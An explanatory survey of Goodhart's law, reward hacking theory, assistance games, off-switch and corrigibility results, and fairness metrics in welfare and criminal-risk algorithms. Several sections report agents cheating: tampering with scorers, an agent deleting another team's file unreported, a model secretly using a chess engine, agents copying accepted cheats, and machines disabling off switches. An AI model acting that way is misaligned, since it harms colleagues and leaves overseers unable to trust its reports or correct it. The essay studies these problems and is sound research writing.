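If the amounts of code and review both start at 1, output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and review stays the same, output rises only to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. One more reviewer would then help the company more than any further improvement in writing code, but a team judged by its commits would have no reason to hire one.

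People write software for others to use, so there is a further stage after release. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and it is not yet possible to tell which from the data.

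## What happens when a system is optimised hard against its measure?

Medical cost was a poor guide to patients' needs even before anyone tried to raise it. Other proxies track the intended outcome well until a person or a training process selects for high scores, which breaks the link. For example, users' thumbs-up ratings were some evidence of how helpful GPT-4o was, but weaker evidence once OpenAI had trained the model to get them. A team that checks a proxy only on ordinary data can easily miss this failure, because the data may contain none of the cases that selection will produce.

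### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Writers in several fields described the problem in the 1970s. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it is meant to monitor. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, points out that these claims differ. Goodhart was describing a statistical relationship that breaks when the rules change, and Campbell was describing people who exploit a metric. The popular version, that a measure becomes a bad measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

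Steven Kerr, a management scholar, gave a simpler diagnosis in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, also from 1975. In one of his examples, universities hope professors will teach well but reward them almost entirely for research. Teaching can suffer without anyone cheating, because a professor who neglects students to write papers is doing what the university rewards.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people often lump together:

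| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score | Height helps in basketball, but the tallest players are rarely the best |
| Extremal | The highest scores come from conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
| Causal | Acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal | A company builds many windmills on a windy site, and they slow the wind |
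| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims exploits the measure | Officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras |

The regressional kind is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but it is the mildest. Suppose a test score is true quality plus random error, and the two vary by the same amount. A candidate who scores 4 points above average is then only about 2 points better than average, because half the lead is luck. The top scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls this kind the easiest to beat, since the expected luck can be calculated and subtracted. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, questions whether it should count as a form of Goodhart's law.

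Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system gets better at finding high scores. For example, very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall people, so a club that recruited by height alone would do worse than the ordinary correlation between height and ability suggests.

### A measure that counts half of what matters

A measure can be right at first and wrong later. Suppose an AI agent has 100 hours to divide between new features (a hours) and security repairs (b hours). The total value to the company is √a + √b, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The company measures only a.

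| Hours on features | Hours on security | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

Between 20 and 50 hours, the measure and the value rise together. A company that tested its measure in this range would find that the measure ranked every plan correctly. Beyond 50 hours, each further gain on the measure reduces the value, by a larger amount each time. Moving the final hour from security to features reduces the value by 0.95, which is more than the 0.73 the agent gained by moving the first 30 hours.

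*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) describes this pattern in general terms. If an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". That is very bad if people care about one of those variables. The agent in the example takes hours away from security because it can use them to raise its score.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented in 2020) turned this into a theorem. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering another. The person gives a robot a measure that covers fewer than L attributes, and the robot gradually raises that measure as high as possible.

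If this process settles down, every attribute outside the measure ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, if such an attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise something in the measure.

The main theorem is stronger, showing that the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low, as long as an attribute outside the measure can fall far enough. In the example, the value stops falling at 10 because hours cannot go below zero. If the value were ln a + ln b instead, it would fall without limit as b approached zero.

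The theorem needs a condition, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove is necessary and sufficient. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The typical reason it holds is diminishing returns. The condition fails if the value is simply a + b, because the agent can then move all the hours to features without doing any harm. The theorem describes only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the harm begins. A company that stopped its agent at 50 hours would have gained from using the faulty measure.

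Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the measure covers only revenue and engagement, the site ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

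The paper also examines two repairs. In one, the robot keeps everything outside the measure exactly as it was, so any gain in a suitably built measure is a real gain. But in the example with 100 hours, holding security at 80 leaves no hours to add to features. It is also hard to make a robot leave unchanged many things that nobody has listed.

The other fix is to change the measure along the way. People reward whatever currently brings the most value for the resources it uses, and switch when something else becomes more valuable. At the start of the example, an extra hour on features adds twice as much value as one on security, so counting features is the right measure. At 50 hours the two add equal value, and the company should stop counting features. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world no faster than people can react, and lets them change its measure.

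### Why a safe proxy is hard to find

One might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the real aim but can never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this idea a precise form. Let J be the expected return of a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

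If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen's 1 point can at most cancel out a difference in the rooms the proxy counts. Ignoring small differences in value can also be safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

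Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose all three rooms are worth the same, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 point on the proxy, and its true score is also 1. Another robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom on 90% of days. It averages only 0.9 on the proxy, but its true score is 1.9, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

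Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment in their framework. Once an agent may choose among all policies, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those for which one of the two rewards is constant. The first kind doesn't simplify the true reward, and a constant proxy gives the agent nothing to learn from. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only those nearly free of randomness, doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, though the theorem doesn't make them easy to find.

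The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks any two policies wrongly, even if no training process would ever find them. For example, a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover it. Training on a hackable proxy is therefore not guaranteed to be safe, but it may still go well.

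### How far a reward model can be pushed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measures when training goes badly for language models. Engineers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgements for the study would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

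The large model's score rose at first and then fell, although the small model's score continued to rise. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's answers have shifted from the original's. Two formulas fitted the gain in the large model's score:

Choosing the best of n answers: gain = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how useful the small reward model is at the start, and β how quickly it becomes misleading. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and would fall to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, could take more optimisation before the score fell. Adding a KL divergence penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the large model's score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

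These experiments are now old, and Gao and colleagues explain why people should not extrapolate from them. The models could pick up a misleading correlate of quality, such as the length of an answer, but they were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought the formulas might stop holding once models could do so. Earlier work on games and simulated control had found more abrupt failures. Skalse and colleagues describe cases where the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

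Later theory gives one reason why some proxies fail badly and others do not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. If such gaps are common enough, optimising hard for the measure leads to cases where the gap is huge. The result may be useless for the goal, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful, which they call the strong form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the gap is not independent of the goal.

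A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a system writes n answers and submits the one with the highest score. The true quality of the answers has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds random error of the same size. In a second version, one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault in the scorer and gets 100 points whatever its quality. The table gives the average true quality of the submitted answer:

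| Answers to choose from | Ordinary errors only | With the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

With ordinary errors, selecting from more answers always helps, although each tenfold increase adds less. A team that tests the scorer on 100 answers will probably miss the rare fault, but when selecting from 100,000, the fault makes the result no better than an answer picked at random. The result is worse than a random pick if the answers that trigger the fault are worse than average.

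Limiting the selection to 1,000 answers would keep most of the benefit here. A penalty on KL divergence is a less reliable limit. Suppose the original model gives a certain faulty answer once in a billion times, and that answer scores a million points. Training that raises its frequency to 1% adds about 10,000 points to the average score but increases the KL divergence by only 0.15, less than the 0.19 added by always choosing the better of two answers. So the model's average score can be very high within a tight limit on KL divergence, even though 99% of its answers are no better than before.

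*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper, proves that a KL penalty cannot rule out this outcome when extreme errors are common enough. The penalty works when errors are independent of quality and extreme ones are rare enough, and the reward models the researchers tested appeared to have errors of this kind.

In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the strict definition of hacking with one based on whether optimisation leaves people worse off than before. Under their definition, a proxy must first be correlated with the true reward under an existing policy, and it is hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns a lower true return than that existing policy. According to their theory, it is better to limit how far the agent strays into unusual situations than to limit how unusual each action is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct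 a faulty reward function and proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired version is not hackable in this sense.

### How often current agents cheat

AI agents can now run programs, edit files and read the tests that will score their work, so many can manipulate a measure in ways that the models of 2022 could not. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the tracker counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

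| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The measure was free space, which did not include what the other team needed.

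There are too few scenarios to rank neighbouring models reliably. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

Cheating rates also depend on what agents are told. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected.

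*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, told to play chess as a test of its "ability", used a chess program in all 20 attempts and did not disclose this in its final answers. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, the model used the program in none of five attempts, and lost. The original instructions may have been ambiguous, so some of what researchers count as cheating could be a reasonable reading of a vague request. But that reading does not obviously explain why the model left the program out of its answers.

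Counts of cheating are themselves proxies. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to read through each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not as true rates. If developers trained their models to avoid detection by such a monitor, the count could fall even if the models cheated just as often.

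*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), a study of older Claude models at Anthropic, found a related problem with tests of good conduct. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on cases much like the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the training cases were quite different from the test. A high score after the first kind of training is therefore much weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same score after the second.

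### Proxies that survive

Plenty of proxies hold up under strong optimisation. In a 2022 study that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote faulty rewards for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in only five. Skalse and colleagues judged that year that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. Agents have since become more capable, but more capable agents do not necessarily cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available and has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. People do not always game their targets either. The developers whose company told them to double their merged pull requests did not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

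Omissions from a measure matter most when the omitted quality competes with what the measure counts. A cleaning robot's owner can leave wall colour out of the measure, because repainting the walls would not make the floor any cleaner. Leaving out noise is riskier if a louder motor cleans faster. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion about training language models on human preferences. Such training improves results if the objective is stable and matches what users want, but it can amplify the error if the learned reward does not match true quality. Training on one fixed set of preferences can also destroy information that a later user with different aims needs.

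The range of actions available to the system also matters. A conventional chess program can be trained only to win, for any length of time, because it can only make legal moves, and winning by legal moves is what its makers want. GPT-6 Astra was also trying to win at chess, but it could run other programs, so the same measure rewarded it for using a stronger chess program.

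## Can a system be built to treat its measure as uncertain?

Hard optimisation does so much damage partly because the system treats the stated measure as a complete account of what people want. Russell and Norvig instead propose machines that start out uncertain about the measure. They argue that such a machine has a reason to act cautiously, ask permission, learn from what people do and let people overrule it.

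### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a reward function that a designer has already written. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect the robot to meet lava, so her reward function doesn't account for it. A robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through the lava.

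Alice wrote her reward with certain places in mind, so it is good evidence of what she wants there but poor evidence of what she wants elsewhere. The robot can use this evidence in three steps.

First, it works out how it would behave in Alice's training environment if it followed her stated reward. Call the average amount of each terrain it would cross φ. Second, it considers many possible true rewards, each a list of weights w for the different terrains, and checks how well that behaviour would score under each. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to behaviour they really like:

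P(stated reward | true reward w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ)

Here w·φ is the score of the behaviour under w, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. This step also requires a comparison with the other rewards Alice could have written. Computing it exactly takes too long, so the researchers approximate it. Third, the robot plans cautiously, using the whole range of likely rewards.

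In Alice's case, the training environment has no lava, so φ is zero for lava and the weight on lava has no effect on the score. Every possible lava weight stays as likely as it was before. The robot learns that Alice dislikes grass but remains uncertain about her opinion of lava.

The third step matters as much as the second. Suppose a direct route takes four steps, one of them through lava, and a detour takes eight. Each step costs 1 point, and the lava itself is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20:

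| True value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +20 | 16 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −24 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average score drives through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava was worth 0. So uncertainty doesn't change what a robot does unless it can learn more before it acts or is designed to avoid risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

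The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava squares less often than one that followed the stated reward literally. The method also helped against a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

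In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava. It received 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava about as well as before, because rewards that penalised lava's unfamiliar numbers fitted the evidence as well as the designer's reward did. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into the three known types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

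The worst-case rule can also make the robot miss rewards. In the table, lava might be worth +20, and a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer questions.

### Why uncertainty gives a reason to ask

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a customer's garden. There is a 0.8 probability that she doesn't mind, in which case the shortcut is worth +10. If she does mind, it is worth −60. A slow route round the garden is worth +6, and asking her subtracts 1 point for the interruption.

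| Plan | She doesn't mind (0.8) | She minds (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut | 10 | −60 | −4 |
| Take the slow route | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, then choose | 9 | 5 | 8.2 |

Asking is the best plan even though nobody gave the robot points for asking. Her answer raises the robot's average score by 3.2 points, so the robot should ask as long as interrupting her takes away fewer points than that. If the chance that she minds is below about 1.5%, the robot does better to take the shortcut without asking, and if the chance is above 75%, it does better to go round without asking.

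The result also depends on how often her answers are right. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is worth 6.56, which is still more than the slow route. If she is wrong more than about 13% of the time, asking isn't worth the interruption.

An assistance game is the general form of this situation. In the version defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on, but both know the initial probability of each possibility. Sharing the reward gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn.

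*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the same reasoning to whether a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, shut itself down for a score of 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the action is the shortcut and the person always decides correctly, acting is worth −4 and waiting is worth 8. But if the machine is certain that the shortcut is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting. If it also assigns some chance to the person pressing the switch by mistake, it does better to disable the switch.

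### An assistant that has not seen the plan

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a game about placing and breaking blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct change to the building earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

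A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, mostly failed. An untrained assistant usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so the assistant first learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. In tests with a simulated person and houses that were not in the training data, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

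Laidlaw and colleagues also compared it with two assistants trained more like today's commercial ones, this time with a more realistic simulated person:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what a builder would do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
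| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with different helpers. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

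The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human ratings, which developers use for most chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues thought people would find it too hard to rate single moves in the game, such as a step to the left. So the study shows that assistance games can work at this scale, but not that they beat the usual way of training a chatbot.

### Language models that ask

Unlike an overcautious robot, chatbots often ask too few questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten language models on ambiguous requests and found that they tended to answer too early instead of asking what the user meant. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied how models handled instructions to place a piece that they could confuse with another. Models asked more questions when they were less certain which piece was meant, but their uncertainty was too weak a signal to reliably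 indicate when they should ask.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make the calculation explicit in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and rate how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its response. It asks the question only if the improvement is worth more than the user's time, as in the garden example.

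In one test, an agent cooked in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat a system that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. That lead depended on giving REVOIR examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it roughly matched that system while asking an eleventh as many questions.

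The other test used 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. In the version where users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because a quick answer followed by a correction often took no more of the user's time than a question would have. In a comparison using a small language model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. Letting an ordinary model reason for longer did not have this effect. Beyond a low level of effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer to whatever it had assumed the question meant.

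These users were simulated by language models. Human annotators agreed with their decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is decent, but real people might still behave differently. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of a question that is useful only together with a second one.

### When the model of people is wrong

To infer people's preferences from their behavior, a system needs a model of how the two are connected. Russell and Norvig call this one of the principal difficulties, because preferences affect choices through very complicated mental processes. If the model is wrong, the system can, for example, mistake something people do as a means to an end for the end itself.

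The Minecraft experiments show how much the choice of human model matters. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of a human builder. The two that assumed people act almost perfectly rationally predicted real players badly, and assistants trained with them performed worst. The best models combined planning with imitation of real players, using at most 18 recorded sessions from five people. Developers can therefore answer the objection in practice by testing a model of people against real behaviour and replacing it if it predicts badly. But a building game shows the person's progress block by block, and it would take much longer to find out whether a model of someone choosing a career was right.

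A wrong model can even leave a person unable to correct the machine. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who each add one block to an unfinished shape. The person wants one of two results:

- The square needs both new blocks at the side.
- The L-shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the person wants the L-shape, but she wants the square. She puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that someone who wanted the square would always do this, and that someone who wanted the L-shape would do it half the time, so its probability for the square rises from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. The robot still considers the L-shape more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side. Whenever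 the robot starts out more than two thirds sure that she wants the L-shape, it builds the L-shape whatever she does.

To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person is trying to be understood. If she wanted the L-shape, she would put her block on top, because that rules out the square. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the square, and the person can get either shape, however confident the robot was at first that she wanted the other.

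Critics objected that such a robot depends even more on its model of people, because many users don't choose their actions as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if its model is inaccurate. The example supports both sides. If people who want the L-shape choose their first block at random, the new robot builds the wrong shape for 40% of users, compared with 20% for the old one. But users who get the wrong shape from the new robot can learn to signal differently next time, while users who want the square can never get it from the old one.

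### Confidence in an error

An uncertain machine asks only about things to which it assigns enough uncertainty. If the delivery robot wrongly put the chance that the customer would mind at only 1%, it would cross her garden without asking. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a worse case, in which the error makes every human instruction irrelevant.

In his example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows the value of the risky action and can advise the machine. But in one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so its program values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Since both values are higher than 1, the machine still takes the risky action after correctly updating on the person's advice. This loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, which brings the average across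 all machines down to about −1 even if the person always gives the best advice. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine treats it as more advice.

This does not contradict the theorems about off switches, which assume that the machine's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when that assumption fails. *Human Control* (2023) later proved that a machine in an assistance game shuts down when it should under certain conditions, including that the machine knows everything the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unneeded shutdown.

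Carey finds that a shutdown command works better when it is built into the machine separately from its reasoning about rewards. The person can then order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, for an average of 0.9 points. Even this fails if the faulty machine can avoid the place where the switch works. Rewarding the machine for accepting a shutdown creates new problems. If the reward is large, machines that work properly shut down to collect it. If the reward only makes up for what the machine would lose by shutting down, any small advantage in avoiding the switch is enough to make the machine avoid it.

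Another published proposal has the machine follow instructions for a trial period and check whether its model predicts them well. Carey accepts that this could catch some errors but expects others to get through. He recommends designs whose safety depends on one small, carefully checked component, because it is much harder to make sure that all of a machine's beliefs about human values are right.

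### Wishes that change

In early assistance games, the person had one fixed goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the person can want something different in every round, and gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for them. In the long run, the person and the AI together earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee a higher share.

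The learning can be slow. In the basic version, halving the average shortfall below that guaranteed level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree in advance on a code that links sequences of actions to strategies, it takes only about four times as many.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions that often fail outside the model. First, the sequence of wishes must be fixed before the game begins, even though neither side knows it in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are basic limits on what an assistant can learn if later wishes may depend on what happened earlier, as they do when a music service's suggestions change its listeners' tastes. Second, the assistant must see the true reward after every round, which nobody can provide for many real systems.

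### Moving the problem into the starting beliefs

A designer who doesn't write down one reward must still decide which rewards are possible and how likely each is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless these starting beliefs include something close to the true reward. For instance, if the robot saw each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no simple weighting of the three colours would describe what Alice wants. Carey adds that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that nobody can do exact calculations over all possible worlds and values.

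The replies so far are practical ways for a designer to cover far more possibilities than anyone could write down. In the harder lava experiment, the designer didn't have to list lava as a possibility, because the raw observations already distinguished it from the other terrains. AssistanceZero learned what houses tend to look like from a collection of examples. REVOIR uses a language model to generate guesses about what a user might mean, and can add new ones as the conversation goes on.

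AssistanceZero's starting beliefs include an enormous number of houses, but in all of them a correct block is worth 1 point no matter who places it. The beliefs still leave out the possibility that a person enjoys making roofs and wants to be left to do it. However often she removes the assistant's roof tiles, the assistant can only conclude that she wants a different roof.

The standard assistance game also assumes there is a true reward to find. The other main difficulty Russell and Norvig identify is that people may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group. If the garden belongs to a couple who disagree about the shortcut, the robot can ask them both and still not know which route to take.

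## Whose wishes should the measure express, and what does the law require?

The designer, owner, users, people affected and regulator may all want different things from the same system, so Russell and Norvig's advice to measure what "one" wants to be achieved doesn't settle whose wishes count. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, was meant to pick out welfare applications for staff to investigate. City officials wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors, and forecast savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Applicants wanted the right payment on time, without officials demanding their bank records or turning up at their homes, and the law required equal treatment.

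In the medical examples, a missed disease or an unnecessary operation would harm the same patient, so she can say how she weighs one against the other. In a welfare office, weighing the two mistakes means choosing between people, because the public pays for a missed error while an honest applicant goes through a needless investigation.

### One model, four metrics

Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to treat different groups equally well, which can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

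| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who need no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those it flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three metrics, but Dutch applicants do worse on the fourth because flags on them are more often wrong. An official who chose the fourth metric could have reported a bias against Dutch people and tried to correct it, perhaps in a way that harmed non-Dutch applicants.

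The city chose the second metric, the false positive share, because needless investigations harm people and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It argued that the fourth metric measured the efficiency of the predictions rather than their effect on vulnerable groups. A weakness of the false positive share is that it can be low even when a model wrongly flags every honest applicant in a group. If 90% of the group's applications contained errors, the share would be only 10%.

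### Why the criteria conflict

The same dispute arose in 2016 over COMPAS, Northpointe's software that gives American criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why they could both be true.

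Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups it finds 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of its flags are correct:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The program could raise group B's rate to 40% by flagging another 240 people there who would not reoffend, but then only 27% of its flags in that group would be correct.

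Chouldechova gives the general relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

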